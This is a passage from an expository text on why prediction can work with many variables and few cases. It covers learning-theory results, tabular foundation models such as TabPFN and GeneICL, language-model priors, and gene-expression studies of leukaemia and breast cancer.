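p if k is 1 or 2, and p^(k/2) if k is above 2

An algorithm exists that succeeds with this many cases without knowing g. Methods based on low-degree polynomials of the data, a broad class, provably need at least this many. An exhaustive search always needs only on the order of p cases.

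| Outcome | Generative exponent | Cases for efficient learning, p = 10,000 (constants omitted) |
|---|---|---|
| Any steadily rising function of z | 1 | 10^4 |
| z³ − 3z | 1 | 10^4 |
| z² | 2 | 10^4 |
| Sign of z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 10^8 |
| Sign of z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 6 | 10^12 |

Most functions that researchers study, including all polynomials, have an exponent of at most 2. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) note in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* that functions with higher exponents are usually artificial, since a small change makes them easier. The exception is the family in the last two rows.

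### Fixed kernels and networks that learn features

A kernel method predicts a new case from its similarity to each training case, using a similarity measure chosen in advance. This amounts to ridge regression on a fixed list of features, such as all products of two variables. With 10,000 genes there are about 50 million such products. If the outcome is a product of two weighted sums over all the genes, it is a dense weighted sum of these 50 million features. Learning it is then like the dense problems with independent variables, where only a share n/p of the signal can be recovered from n cases. Here p is about 50 million, so even a million cases would be enough to recover only about 2% of the signal.

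But the two weighted sums have only 20,000 weights in total. The kernel method cannot benefit from this because its similarity measure weights all directions equally, and the analyst chooses that measure without knowing which directions matter.

A neural network can learn the directions. A two-layer network computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x + b_m)

where each w_j·x is a weighted sum of the variables and σ is a fixed non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights inside σ as well as those outside it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, proved that such a network can learn a multi-index model from a number of cases that grows almost in proportion to p, which is close to the limit for any method. Earlier proofs for a similarly broad class of functions needed about p² cases.

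Their proof shows how training finds the hidden directions. Early in training, each step roughly multiplies the weights w_j by a matrix like the one above, with a transformed outcome in place of y. Repeated multiplication strengthens the hidden directions relative to the noise, but after too many steps all the weights point in the strongest direction and the network loses the others. The analyst therefore has to train the first layer long enough to reduce the noise, stop before the other directions are lost, and then train the second layer.

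The result has been shown for polynomial functions of normally distributed variables, when the outcomes have no noise and the network is trained one layer at a time. It requires all the hidden directions to be visible in the matrix from the start. Zhang and co-workers do not know whether it extends to functions in which one direction becomes visible only after the network has learned another.

Noise can separate what is possible from what is practical even when the generative exponent is 2. Defilippis and colleagues studied

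y = √λ · σ(z) + noise

where σ is symmetric around zero and λ is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. As λ becomes small, an unlimited search needs a number of cases of order p/λ to find anything of the direction. The best known fast methods need order p/λ^β. The noise sensitivity exponent β is the smallest whole number for which

E[ σ(z)^β · (z² − 1) ] ≠ 0

For σ(z) = z² − 1, β is 1 and there is no gap between the fast methods and an unlimited search. For σ(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, β is 2, so if λ is 0.01, the fast methods need about 100 times as many cases, leaving constants aside. The gap is usually limited, because no polynomial of degree below 20 has a β above 2. However, weak signals are common in medicine, and a factor of 1/λ can be large.

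### Functions built from small parts

The third structure allows the outcome to depend on every variable in many directions, provided that the function consists of small parts. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, call a function compositionally sparse if it combines a number of parts that grows only polynomially with p, and each part has at most a small, fixed number of inputs. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, gives the example

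((x₁x₂)(x₃x₄)) · ((x₅x₆)(x₇x₈))

in which seven multiplications, each with two inputs, form a tree with three levels.

A table for an arbitrary function of eight yes/no variables has 256 entries, but a tree of seven two-input parts needs only 7 × 4 = 28. For 1,024 variables, the full table has 2^1,024 entries and the tree has 4,092. Sixty patients supply at most 60 bits, which is too few to learn even the tree's 4,092 entries unless many of its parts are alike.

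A 2017 theorem by Poggio and co-workers compares how many parameters shallow and deep networks need to approximate a compositionally sparse function to within ε. A shallow network, with one hidden layer, needs on the order of ε^(−p) parameters, and no better guarantee is possible. A deep network whose connections follow the parts of the function needs only on the order of p · ε^(−2).

| Variables (p) | Shallow network, ε = 0.1 | Deep network, ε = 0.1 |
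|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10^8 | 800 |
| 20 | 10^20 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 10,000 |

The exponent 2 applies when each part has two inputs and its output changes at most in proportion to changes in those inputs. In general, the exponent is the number of inputs to each part divided by the part's smoothness. The parts also must not be too steep, because errors build up from level to level. Poggio shows that if each level adds an error of at most ε and magnifies earlier errors at most K-fold, with K at least 1, the final error after L levels can be as large as L · K^(L−1) · ε. For ten levels and K = 2, this is 5,120ε.

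Danhofer and colleagues also prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently, meaning in time polynomial in the input size, is compositionally sparse. At each step, a computer changes its memory by a fixed rule that depends on only a few symbols, so one can draw the whole calculation as a circuit with one layer per step. Each gate has a few inputs, and the number of gates grows only polynomially. The researchers conclude that compositional sparsity is very likely present in all current learning problems.

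The theorem makes compositional sparsity a weak form of simplicity. If nearly every function anyone could compute is compositionally sparse, the claim that prediction requires it rules out very little.

### How many cases compositional functions require

Theorems about the size of a network do not say how many cases it needs. Earlier work on learning compositional functions found that the squared error can fall at a rate of about

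n^(−2b/(2b+c))

where c is the number of inputs of the hardest part and b its smoothness. This is Stone's rate with c in place of p. With c = 2 and b = 1, halving the error takes four times as many cases, however many variables there are. But the result applies only to networks with fewer parameters than cases, while most modern networks have far more.

Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, removed this restriction by limiting the overall size of the weights instead of their number. For a tree of two-input parts, with smoothness 1, their bound on the excess error falls as

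n^(−1/(6 log₂ p + 2))

The bound depends on the number of variables only through its logarithm, so it formally avoids the curse. For eight variables, though, the exponent is −1/20, and halving the bound takes about a million times as many cases. For 1,024 variables it takes 2^62 times as many. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee for any sample a hospital could collect. Huang and co-workers do not know whether it is sharp, and real networks may learn much faster.

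Both results also assume that the analyst finds the network with the lowest training error among all those allowed. Neither shows that an ordinary training method will find it.

### Short descriptions that are hard to learn

Suppose a tumour's type depends on whether an odd or even number of k particular genes are active. This function, called parity, is sparse, has a short description, and consists of k − 1 parts with two inputs each.

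Very few cases are enough to identify it. Suppose each of the p genes is active in half of all patients, independently of the others. A wrong set of k genes then predicts each patient's type correctly with probability 1/2, and all n types with probability 2^(−n). The number of wrong sets that fit all the cases is therefore, on average, about

(p choose k) / 2^n

which drops below one once n exceeds roughly k log₂ p. For five genes out of 10,000, it is 0.7 with 60 patients and 0.0007 with 70. In principle, then, 70 patients without errors in their labels almost certainly determine the rule.

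Finding the rule is much harder. Trying every set of five genes at a billion sets per second would take 26 years. About 120 patients would be enough for a rule that uses ten genes, but finding it would require the same impossible search as best subset selection.

The usual shortcuts fail because no single gene, and no combination of fewer than k genes, correlates with the outcome. Ranking single genes therefore doesn't show which ones are relevant, and methods that add one gene at a time have no basis for choosing the first. Nearest neighbours fail too, because changing one relevant gene always changes the type. If the analyst codes the genes as +1 and −1 and adds every product of five genes as a variable, parity becomes a sparse linear rule with a single non-zero weight. But there are 8 × 10^17 such products, too many for the lasso.

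If the labels have no errors, a fast method works with about 10,000 patients. Each patient gives one equation in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and a computer can solve 10,000 such equations quickly. Seventy patients give too few equations. Even with enough patients, a small share of wrong labels usually ruins the solution. The sign of a product, listed in the table of generative exponents, is the counterpart of parity for normally distributed variables. When the product involves five hidden directions among 10,000 variables, efficient methods need about 10^10 cases.

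Parity becomes much easier to learn if smaller combinations of the relevant genes also affect the outcome. In the growth score 2a + b + ab, each gene has its own effect, so an analyst can find a and b first and their product afterwards. Danhofer and colleagues describe a family of such functions, called staircase functions, which certain deep networks can learn in polynomial time. Parity would also be easier to learn if the data recorded the intermediate results, such as the parity of the first two relevant genes, of the first three, and so on, because each step would involve only a few variables. Danhofer and colleagues show that any efficiently computable function can be learned from training data on each of its parts.

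Some functions have no known shortcut. A pseudorandom function is easy to compute with a secret key, but without the key no efficient method can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. The encryption program that turned gene readings into tumour types was an example. Goldreich and co-workers proved in 1986 that pseudorandom functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on the assumption that one-way functions exist. No efficient method can learn a pseudorandom function, because a method that predicted it noticeably better than chance would also distinguish it from coin tosses.

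Pseudorandom functions are efficiently computable, so they are compositionally sparse, and a deep network of moderate size can represent them. Because the approximation theorems apply to these functions too, they cannot by themselves explain why networks learn, as Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge. Real relationships must have some further property, which pseudorandom functions lack, that makes them learnable, and training must favour functions that have it.

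### Evidence that networks favour simple functions

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) looked for such a preference in networks small enough to study in detail. The networks took seven yes/no inputs, which have 128 possible combinations, and gave a yes/no output. There are 2^128 possible functions from these inputs to an output. As a substitute for each function's Kolmogorov complexity, the researchers measured how far a standard method could compress the list of its 128 outputs.

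They first gave the networks random weights, without training, and recorded which functions the networks computed. The probability of getting a given function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so the two effects nearly cancel, and the random networks produced simple and complex functions about equally often. By contrast, almost all functions picked at random are complex.

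To test whether this preference matters for prediction, they weakened it by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 combinations until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. The training cases fit 2^64 different functions, and picking one at random is no better than guessing. For simple targets, the networks with the stronger preference made far fewer errors than those with the weaker one. For very complex targets, both did badly, which is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems.

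Even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that the trained networks still tended to learn one more complex than the target.

The same change had a similar effect on images. With 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs for training, networks whose initial weights were drawn from a wider distribution made more errors on new images. Replacing a quarter or half of the digits' labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, reduced the difference.

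The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success, because the team changed the preference and observed the effect on the errors. But the small networks were trained on half of all possible inputs, whereas the hospital's 60 patients cover almost none of the 2^10,000 combinations of 10,000 genes. Mingard and colleagues also could not calculate all the probabilities for images that they calculated for seven inputs. They say their account addresses why large networks generalise at all, not why some generalise much better than others. The features that networks learn during training probably account for part of that difference.

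The preference also can't extend to every function with a short description, or networks would learn pseudorandom functions. The underlying theory gives only an upper limit on the probability of a function with complexity K, roughly 2^(−aK+b) for constants a and b. This limit makes complex functions improbable but doesn't guarantee that simple ones are probable.

A preference for simple functions can do harm when the training data contain a shortcut. If one laboratory processed most samples of one tumour type, a network might learn to recognise the laboratory. This simple rule would predict well on held-out patients from the same source but fail at another hospital. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that for problems that have gone unsolved for decades, a simple rule that seems to work deserves suspicion. It proposes training a small network first to check for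 such shortcuts.

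## When the missing information comes from other data

A network's built-in preference for simple functions is the same for every problem, but earlier data can supply a more specific preference. If a hospital has records of patients with related tumours, it can use them to rule out most of the relationships that fit the data from its 60 new patients. It then needs the new data only to choose among the rest. The true relationship need not be simple in any general sense, as long as it resembles relationships in the earlier data.

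### A Bayesian example

Suppose a single gene out of 10,000 predicts the tumour type and is right for 90% of patients. Each gene is active in half of all patients, independently of the others. The hospital doesn't know which gene is the right one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of gene j after n patients is proportional to

prior_j · 0.9^k · 0.1^(n−k)

where prior_j is the gene's probability before the new data and k is the number of patients whose type it predicts correctly.

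With ten patients, the right gene typically predicts the type correctly for nine of them, but about 107 irrelevant genes do at least as well by chance. Suppose studies of related tumours have produced a shortlist of 20 genes. The hospital puts 90% of the prior probability on these and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 9,980.

| Prior | Right gene before new data | After 10 patients | Patients needed to reach about 50% |
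|---|---|---|---|
| All genes equally likely | 0.01% | 0.4% | 25 |
| Shortlist that includes the right gene | 4.5% | 65% | 8 |
| Shortlist that omits it | 0.001% | 0.04% | 31 |

Each patient provides about 0.53 bits of information about which gene is right. Picking one gene out of 10,000 takes 13.3 bits without a shortlist and 4.5 bits with the good one. With the bad shortlist it takes 16.6 bits, so the hospital needs six more patients than it would without a shortlist. If the hospital had given the other 9,980 genes a probability of zero, no number of patients could have corrected the mistake.

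Earlier data can also make a dense relationship predictable. Suppose a large study has already estimated a weight w⁰_j for every gene. The hospital can then choose new weights that minimise

(sum of squared errors) + λ · [ (w₁ − w⁰₁)² + … + (w_p − w⁰_p)² ]

Ridge regression is the special case in which every w⁰ is zero. With 10,000 independent genes and dense weights, data from 60 patients alone reveal on average only 0.6% of the predictable variation. If the difference between the old weights and the true new weights accounts for 10% of that variation, the old weights capture the other 90% without data from any new patients. But if the old weights are as large as the new ones and unrelated to them, using the old weights unchanged is worse than always predicting the average.

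Fine-tuning a neural network works the same way. Training starts from weights learned on earlier data and continues on the new cases, usually for a short time, so that the weights stay close to their starting values.

### How a tabular foundation model learns to predict

Old weights are useful only if the earlier study measured the same variables. A tabular foundation model avoids this requirement by learning from a very large number of unrelated prediction tasks. The best known is TabPFN, whose second version Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) presented in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. It learned from artificial tables. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from the company that develops the model, describes how a program generates each table:

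1. Choose the number of cases and variables at random.
2. Draw a random network of causes and effects without loops.
3. For each case, fill the starting points of the network with random noise, then calculate every other quantity from its direct causes with randomly chosen functions.
4. Pick some of these quantities as the variables and one as the outcome, and leave the rest out of the table.
5. Post-process the table.

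During training, the network receives a table with some outcomes missing and assigns probabilities to them. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make the true outcomes more probable. Bayesian predictions, with the generator as the prior, have the best average score over all generated tables. *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?* (2025) explains the model to statisticians as approximate Bayesian inference. In the one-gene example, Bayes' rule required a sum over 10,000 candidates. The trained network approximates such a sum without listing the candidates.

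To use the model, the hospital enters its 60 labelled patients and the new patient as one table. The network's weights stay fixed, and a single pass gives the prediction. TabPFN-3 first summarises each variable, then compresses each patient into a fixed-length list of numbers, and finally compares the patients with one another. For a new patient, it calculates

probability of type A = α₁t₁ + … + α₆₀t₆₀

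where t_i is 1 if patient i has type A and 0 otherwise, and the α's are positive and add up to 1. The most similar patients get the largest α's. This is a form of nearest-neighbour prediction, but the network has learned from other tasks how to judge similarity, so thousands of irrelevant genes need not dominate the comparison.

### What the generators take for granted

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no generator of artificial tables can prepare a model for every relationship, so the generator's assumptions determine which relationships the model will handle well. In these tables, unrecorded quantities can affect many variables at once, as hidden factors do. The outcome is also a function built from parts, one for each step in the network of causes.

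Generators for gene data build in more structure. In *TabOmics*, López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for tables with many variables and few cases. They discarded any network in which the outcome shared no cause with any variable, so the outcome was usually at least partly predictable. They also widened some tables by adding 200 to 3,000 variables. Most of the added continuous variables were weighted sums of a few original variables, plus noise, so a table with thousands of variables still had at most 350 underlying ones.

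In *GeneICL*, Bohl, Theus and colleagues (2026) started from real data instead. They trained a network on 547,829 human gene-expression profiles to generate realistic new ones, then invented the outcomes. Each outcome is a random non-linear function of a few principal components, and components that explain more variance are more likely to be chosen. This prior combines two kinds of simplicity, because the outcome depends on few directions and the data vary a lot along most of those directions.

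### Limits on cases and variables

TabPFN's limits have risen quickly. The table uses the ranges that Prior Labs gives for each version.

| Version | Cases | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 (2023) | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 (January 2025) | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 (November 2025) | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 (May 2026) | 1,000,000, or 1,000 | 200, or 20,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (September 2026) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

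Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives a recommended limit of 6,000 variables. According to López-García and colleagues, the software accepts up to 20,000 variables but uses at most 768 in each pass. The default eight passes therefore cover about 6,000 variables, so with 20,000 genes, most would not be used in the prediction unless the analyst adds passes.

TabOmics processes every variable in every pass. Its computing time grows with the square of the number of variables, but it took less than four minutes on a table with 671 patients and 57,133 variables. In *TabPFN-Wide*, Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025) instead continued training an existing TabPFN model on artificial tables with thousands of noisy variables.

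Other groups are also improving their generators. Kong (2026) reports in *Mitra-v2* that a broader mix of artificial data put Amazon's model ahead of all other single models on TabArena, a standard benchmark of 51 data sets.

### Results on gene data

An early test resembled the hospital's problem. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) used 57 bladder samples, each with measurements for 22,283 genes, to predict whether a sample was normal, a biopsy or cancer. The first version of TabPFN was designed for at most 100 variables, so it had to work on subsets of the genes. It clearly beat a support vector machine and XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, and almost matched logistic regression.

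Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3 on six data sets with 102 to 322 cases and 1,117 to 22,215 variables. With 32 passes it had the best score, but it was compared mainly with tree methods and other tabular foundation models. Linear methods are often stronger on gene data, so this result doesn't show whether TabPFN-3 improves on them.

Two later benchmarks include the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties. López-García and colleagues used 46 classification tasks, mostly on tumour types, with 62 to 1,993 cases and up to 57,133 variables. Bohl and colleagues used 27 tasks, including treatment response and prognosis, with a median of 144 cases and about 20,000 genes. Both measured accuracy by AUROC, the ranking score also used for the breast cancer samples. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

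| Method | López-García and colleagues, 46 tasks | Bohl and colleagues, 27 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained for such data (TabOmics or GeneICL) | 0.943 | 0.742 |
| TabPFN (version 3.5 or 3) | 0.942 | 0.726 |
| TabPFN-Wide | 0.936 | 0.731 |
| Elastic net | 0.910 | 0.735 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost or CatBoost) | 0.915 | 0.705 |
| Random forest | 0.914 | 0.690 |

In the first benchmark, the foundation models are clearly ahead, but the comparison partly favours them because the researchers tuned the elastic net but not the trees. Many of the 46 tasks also share patients, so they are not independent tests. In several tasks, other researchers had originally defined the tumour types from gene activity, which makes them easy for any method to predict from genes. The biggest gains came with other measurements, such as the number of copies of stretches of DNA, where a single pass of TabOmics scored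 0.877 and the elastic net 0.731. On 11 older data sets, including the colon and leukaemia data that Ambroise and McLachlan used, the scores were much closer, at 0.946 and 0.936.

In the second benchmark, Bohl and colleagues tuned all the conventional methods. The elastic net beat both TabPFN models and was only 0.007 behind GeneICL. It also had the highest balanced accuracy (the share of correct predictions in each class, averaged over the classes), at 0.621 against GeneICL's 0.592. On 25 tasks with numerical outcomes, GeneICL explained 27.4% of the variation on average, the elastic net 26.2% and a random forest 18.6%. Bohl and colleagues say it is an open question whether the small margin over linear methods reflects the limits of current models or of what can be learned from so few gene profiles.

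They also tested five models that other groups had trained on large collections of gene profiles without outcomes. To make predictions with one of these models, an analyst trains a classifier on the model's description of each patient. All five had AUROCs between 0.613 and 0.684, lower than the random forest's. Unlike TabPFN, these models had been trained on real gene data, but they had not been trained to predict an outcome from a few labelled cases.

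*TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods, including the lasso and ridge regression separately, on 94 biomedical data sets. The foundation model TabICLv2 had the best average rank, 8.0. CatBoost had 9.1, ridge regression 11.2, the lasso 11.4 and a random forest 11.6. The ten best methods did not differ significantly. Some of these data sets have more than 100,000 cases, so the ranking is less informative about small samples than the two gene benchmarks are.

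*TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?* found that a tabular foundation model sometimes beats the lasso even when the lasso's assumptions are correct. One possible reason is that a Bayesian method can leave large weights almost unchanged, while the lasso shrinks them.

### Prior weights from a language model

Tabular foundation models like TabOmics ignore variable names, but these can carry information. Language models are trained on a lot of medical text, so an analyst can ask one how important each gene is likely to be for a given disease. *LLM-Select* (2024) tested this by giving language models only the variables' names and a description of the task. The variables that the best models chose predicted outcomes about as well as those the lasso chose, although the language models had received none of the training cases.

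LLM-Lasso, a method from 2025, combines such judgements with data. If q_j is the importance that the language model assigns to variable j, the penalty becomes

λ · ( |w₁|/q₁^η + … + |w_p|/q_p^η )

where η sets how much the judgements count. With η = 0 this is the ordinary lasso. Take λ = 1, η = 1 and uncorrelated variables, and consider a gene with a least-squares weight of 0.8. The ordinary lasso sets it to zero. If the gene has an importance of 2, its penalty is halved and it keeps a weight of 0.3. But a gene with a least-squares weight of 1.6 and an importance of 0.5 drops out, whereas the ordinary lasso would give it a weight of 0.6.

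In the simulations of *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026), LLM-Lasso did worse than the ordinary lasso when the importance weights were poor. Cross-validation is supposed to prevent this by choosing η = 0 when the weights are uninformative, but it could fail when they were of middling quality. The paper instead proposes using the weights in a spike-and-slab model, a Bayesian method that gives each variable a prior probability of having no effect. Good weights improved this model's results, and bad weights did not make them worse.

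A language model tested on public data may also have been trained on the data set or papers about it. The leukaemia data have been public for more than 25 years, and many papers list the genes that best separate the two types. Using what researchers learned from other patients is legitimate, but if the lists come from the same 72 patients, the test cases influenced the choice of genes. This is the same mistake as selecting variables before cross-validation. The usual remedy is to repeat the selection in every fold, but nobody can retrain the language model without the left-out patients. A fair test needs data that were not public when the model was trained.

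Models trained only on artificial tables can't have memorised real outcomes. Huang (2026) points out in *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* that this is an advantage in forecasting, where a language model might recall how a firm did the following year instead of predicting it. On the one task Huang tested, predicting changes in firms' earnings, Google's tabular model TabFM was more accurate than a fine-tuned language model and several tree methods. Developers can still fit a model to a benchmark indirectly by adjusting the table generator or settings until the scores improve. López-García and colleagues excluded four data sets from their results because they had used them during development.

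### Probing large models with few labels

Researchers who study language models often have many variables and few labels. For example, they may want to use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, to detect whether the text contains a false statement. A small classifier trained on activations is called a probe. One layer of Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, produces 3,584 activations for each word or word fragment, so a linear probe trained on 100 labelled texts can fit any labels perfectly.

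Probes can still predict well from few labels. The language model's original training probably arranged the activations so that many concepts correspond to directions along which the activations vary a lot. A probe with a ridge penalty can then find the right direction, much as ridge regression uses hidden factors.

A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, might make the task even easier. It converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given text. Ideally, each number represents one recognisable concept. If a single number matched the concept of interest, the relationship would have one relevant variable, and by Verzelen's rule of thumb, about 18 cases could be enough even with 10,000 candidate variables.

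Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 data sets. They compared probes on sparse autoencoders with ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the raw activations, under four difficult conditions: few labels, unequal classes, wrong labels and a change between training and test data. For each data set, they used validation data to choose the best method from a collection, once with the autoencoder probes included and once without. The autoencoder probes performed best on some data sets, but including them did not consistently improve results. Rewriting the data in a sparse form evidently adds little when a regularised probe can already use the dense form. The autoencoder also reproduces the activations imperfectly, so it may lose information that the probe needs.

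Later in 2025, Peng, Movva and colleagues replied in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that such negative results concern concepts the researcher has already named and labelled. They argued that sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Their argument does not overturn the result for probing with few labels.

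### When the new task is unlike the earlier ones

A model that relies on earlier data can fail when a new table differs from that data, even if only in size. López-García and colleagues generated tables with 50 labelled cases and three to seven relevant variables among up to 30,000. TabPFN-Wide, which was trained on tables with up to 5,000 variables, predicted about as well as TabOmics within that range. With 30,000 variables, its AUROC was 0.484, no better than guessing, while TabOmics still scored about 0.64. TabOmics was trained on tables with at most 3,350 variables, so exceeding the training range does not always make a model fail.

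The kind of structure also matters. When Bohl and colleagues replaced their gene-based generator with a general-purpose one, the share of variation in numerical outcomes that GeneICL explained fell from 27.1% to 23.8%, below the elastic net's 26.2%. GeneICL's AUROC for classification hardly changed.

New cases may also come from a different source. Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, found that tabular foundation models did very well when training and test cases came from the same source, but even the best fell behind tuned conventional methods when test cases came from a new group, such as another hospital, or a later period. Prior Labs then added more realistic tables of this kind to the generator for TabPFN-3.5. In the company's own tests, the new version matches the best conventional methods on grouped and later data in tables of up to 100,000 cases. Bohl and colleagues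 took the training and test patients for each task from the same study, so their results don't show how well GeneICL would work at another hospital.

Variables of unknown meaning are a problem mainly for language models. If a file labels its genes only with the manufacturer's codes, or the measurements are new, a language model has little basis for ranking them. It may also favour the genes researchers have written about most, which may not be the most predictive. A tabular foundation model can handle unnamed variables because it doesn't use names. For the same reason, it has to work out which genes matter from the 60 patients alone, even when researchers already know that one of them drives the disease.

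## How simple real prediction problems turn out to be

When a rule predicts well from few cases, the problem must have some simple structure, but the result alone doesn't show which kind. A poor result is even harder to interpret, because too few cases, missing variables and pure chance can all produce the same error rate. In some fields, large samples or many competing teams have let researchers at least partly separate these explanations.

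### Tumour types that affect thousands of genes

In *Molecular Classification of Cancer* (1999), Golub, Slonim and colleagues measured 6,817 genes in 38 bone marrow samples, 27 with one type of acute leukaemia and 11 with another. Many later studies reused these data. To predict the type, they combined the 50 genes that correlated best with it in a weighted vote, giving more weight to genes that separated the types well. The rule made no prediction when the vote was close. On 34 new samples, some from blood instead of marrow and some prepared in other laboratories, it made 29 predictions, all correct. With only 29 cases, the true accuracy of these predictions could still be as low as 88%.

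Rules with 10 to 200 genes did equally well, so a short list was enough. But the relationship was far from sparse, since about 1,100 more genes correlated with the type than one would expect by chance. Golub and colleagues also had a computer sort the samples into two groups without using the types. One group contained 24 samples of the first type and one of the second, and the other contained ten of the second type and three of the first. The difference between the types is therefore one of the strongest patterns in the data. A hidden factor that moves many genes at once would produce these results.

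Golub and colleagues also tried to use the same genes to predict the response to chemotherapy of 15 adults with the second type of leukaemia, of whom eight did not respond and seven had long remissions. They did not find an unusually large number of genes that correlated with the response, and their rules predicted it poorly. With 15 patients, the best of 6,817 irrelevant genes would have a correlation of about 0.8 with the response by chance, so even a gene strongly related to the response could go unnoticed. The poor predictions therefore do not show that the response depends on the genes in a complicated way, or that it does not depend on them at all.

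Wang and Simon (2011), in *Microarray-based cancer prediction using single genes*, classified the samples in eleven cancer data sets using only one of the thousands of genes in each set. They chose the gene again each time they left out a sample for testing. The table compares this rule with the best of four standard classifiers on eight of the data sets. The second column gives the number of genes whose average expression differed between the classes at a significance level of 0.001.

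| Data | Genes that differ | Accuracy with one gene | Best of four standard classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer 1 | 7,561 | 98% | 98% |
| Melanoma | 7,263 | 97% | 97% |
| Gastric tumour | 4,798 | 89% | 97% |
| Prostate cancer | 812 | 89% | 93% |
| Breast cancer 2 | 180 | 58% | 73% |
| Myeloma | 172 | 68% | 79% |
| Pancreatic cancer | 58 | 69% | 65% |
| Lymphoma | 2 | 74% | 66% |

Single-gene rules worked best on datasets where thousands of genes differed between the classes. Any of those genes could stand in for the rest, so the success of a one-gene rule is not evidence that only one gene is relevant. Where few genes differed, every method did poorly, and some of the gaps between methods may be due to chance. In the myeloma data, predictions from one of the ten highest-ranked genes would have been right 92% of the time, but Wang and Simon could identify that gene only by checking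 its accuracy on all the samples. Without that check, an analyst would have had no reason to choose it over the other nine.

### Many gene lists for breast cancer

Predicting how a disease will develop is usually harder than recognising its type. In 2002 Laura van 't Veer and colleagues published a list of 70 genes that predicted whether a breast cancer would spread within five years. Other groups published their own lists, with almost no genes in common. In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) asked whether differences in patients and laboratories explained this. They applied van 't Veer's method to her data alone, which covered 96 patients and 5,852 genes.

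They ranked the genes by their correlation with the outcome in 77 patients and built one prediction rule from the top 70 genes, another from the next 70, and so on. Seven of the later sets predicted as well as the first, including the genes ranked 701 to 770. Only 19 patients remained for testing, so a single comparison is imprecise. But they repeated the procedure with 1,000 random choices of the 77 patients, and in more than 70% of these repeats at least one lower-ranked set did as well as the top 70.

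The ranking was unstable because many genes had similar correlations with the outcome. About 1,234 genes were related to the outcome, allowing for 10% false discoveries. The strongest correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5, and chance variation in a sample of 77 patients shifts each correlation by about 0.1. When Ein-Dor and colleagues simulated new samples by drawing 77 patients, allowing repeats, two lists of 70 genes shared 12.2 genes on average, compared with 0.8 for two lists chosen at random.

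Several genes from the lower-ranked sets help control cell division, so the rate of division may be one hidden factor behind many of the lists. *Bad estimation, good prediction* cites the interchangeable lists as evidence against a unique small set of driving genes. The paper also explains why the best rule can be dense even if only one gene in a correlated group affects the outcome directly. Suppose the true activities of genes 1 and 2 each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8, and the outcome equals the true activity of gene 1. With perfect measurements, the best weights are 1 and 0. If each measurement has added noise of variance 0.5, they become 0.53 and 0.25, because the measurement of gene 2 helps correct the error in measuring gene 1. With thousands of correlated and noisy genes, almost every weight can differ from zero.

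In *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, which Kuncheva and colleagues cited, Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006) calculated that it would take several thousand patients for two breast cancer gene lists to share half their genes. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, tested the calculation on 1,372 samples pooled from eight studies. Two lists of 100 genes shared 1.3% of their genes when each came from 100 patients, and 16.6% when each came from 600, which is close to what the calculation predicts for that number.

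The predictions agreed with far fewer training patients than the lists needed. Two rules, each trained on 100 patients, made the same prediction for 83% of new patients. Agreement rose to 95% with 300 training patients and 97% with 500. Separate studies would agree somewhat less often, because Kim drew all the training sets from the same pool, and two sets of 500 shared at least 39% of their patients on average.

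Published rules from different groups agree less. In *Comparison of prognostic gene expression signatures for breast cancer*, Haibe-Kains, Desmedt and colleagues (2008) applied three of them to 198 patients whose data had not been used to create any of them. All three gave the same prediction for 135 patients, so two rules agreed on 79% of patients on average, about as often as Kim's rules did with 100 training patients.

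However, rules can agree without being accurate. Kim's lowest average error was 34.7%, with 500 training patients, compared with 50% for guessing. Two rules trained on 500 patients thus nearly always agreed but were still wrong for about a third of patients. Chance differences between training samples cannot explain most of that error. Either these gene readings contain only limited information about the cancer's future, or they contain more and all the rules miss the same part of it.

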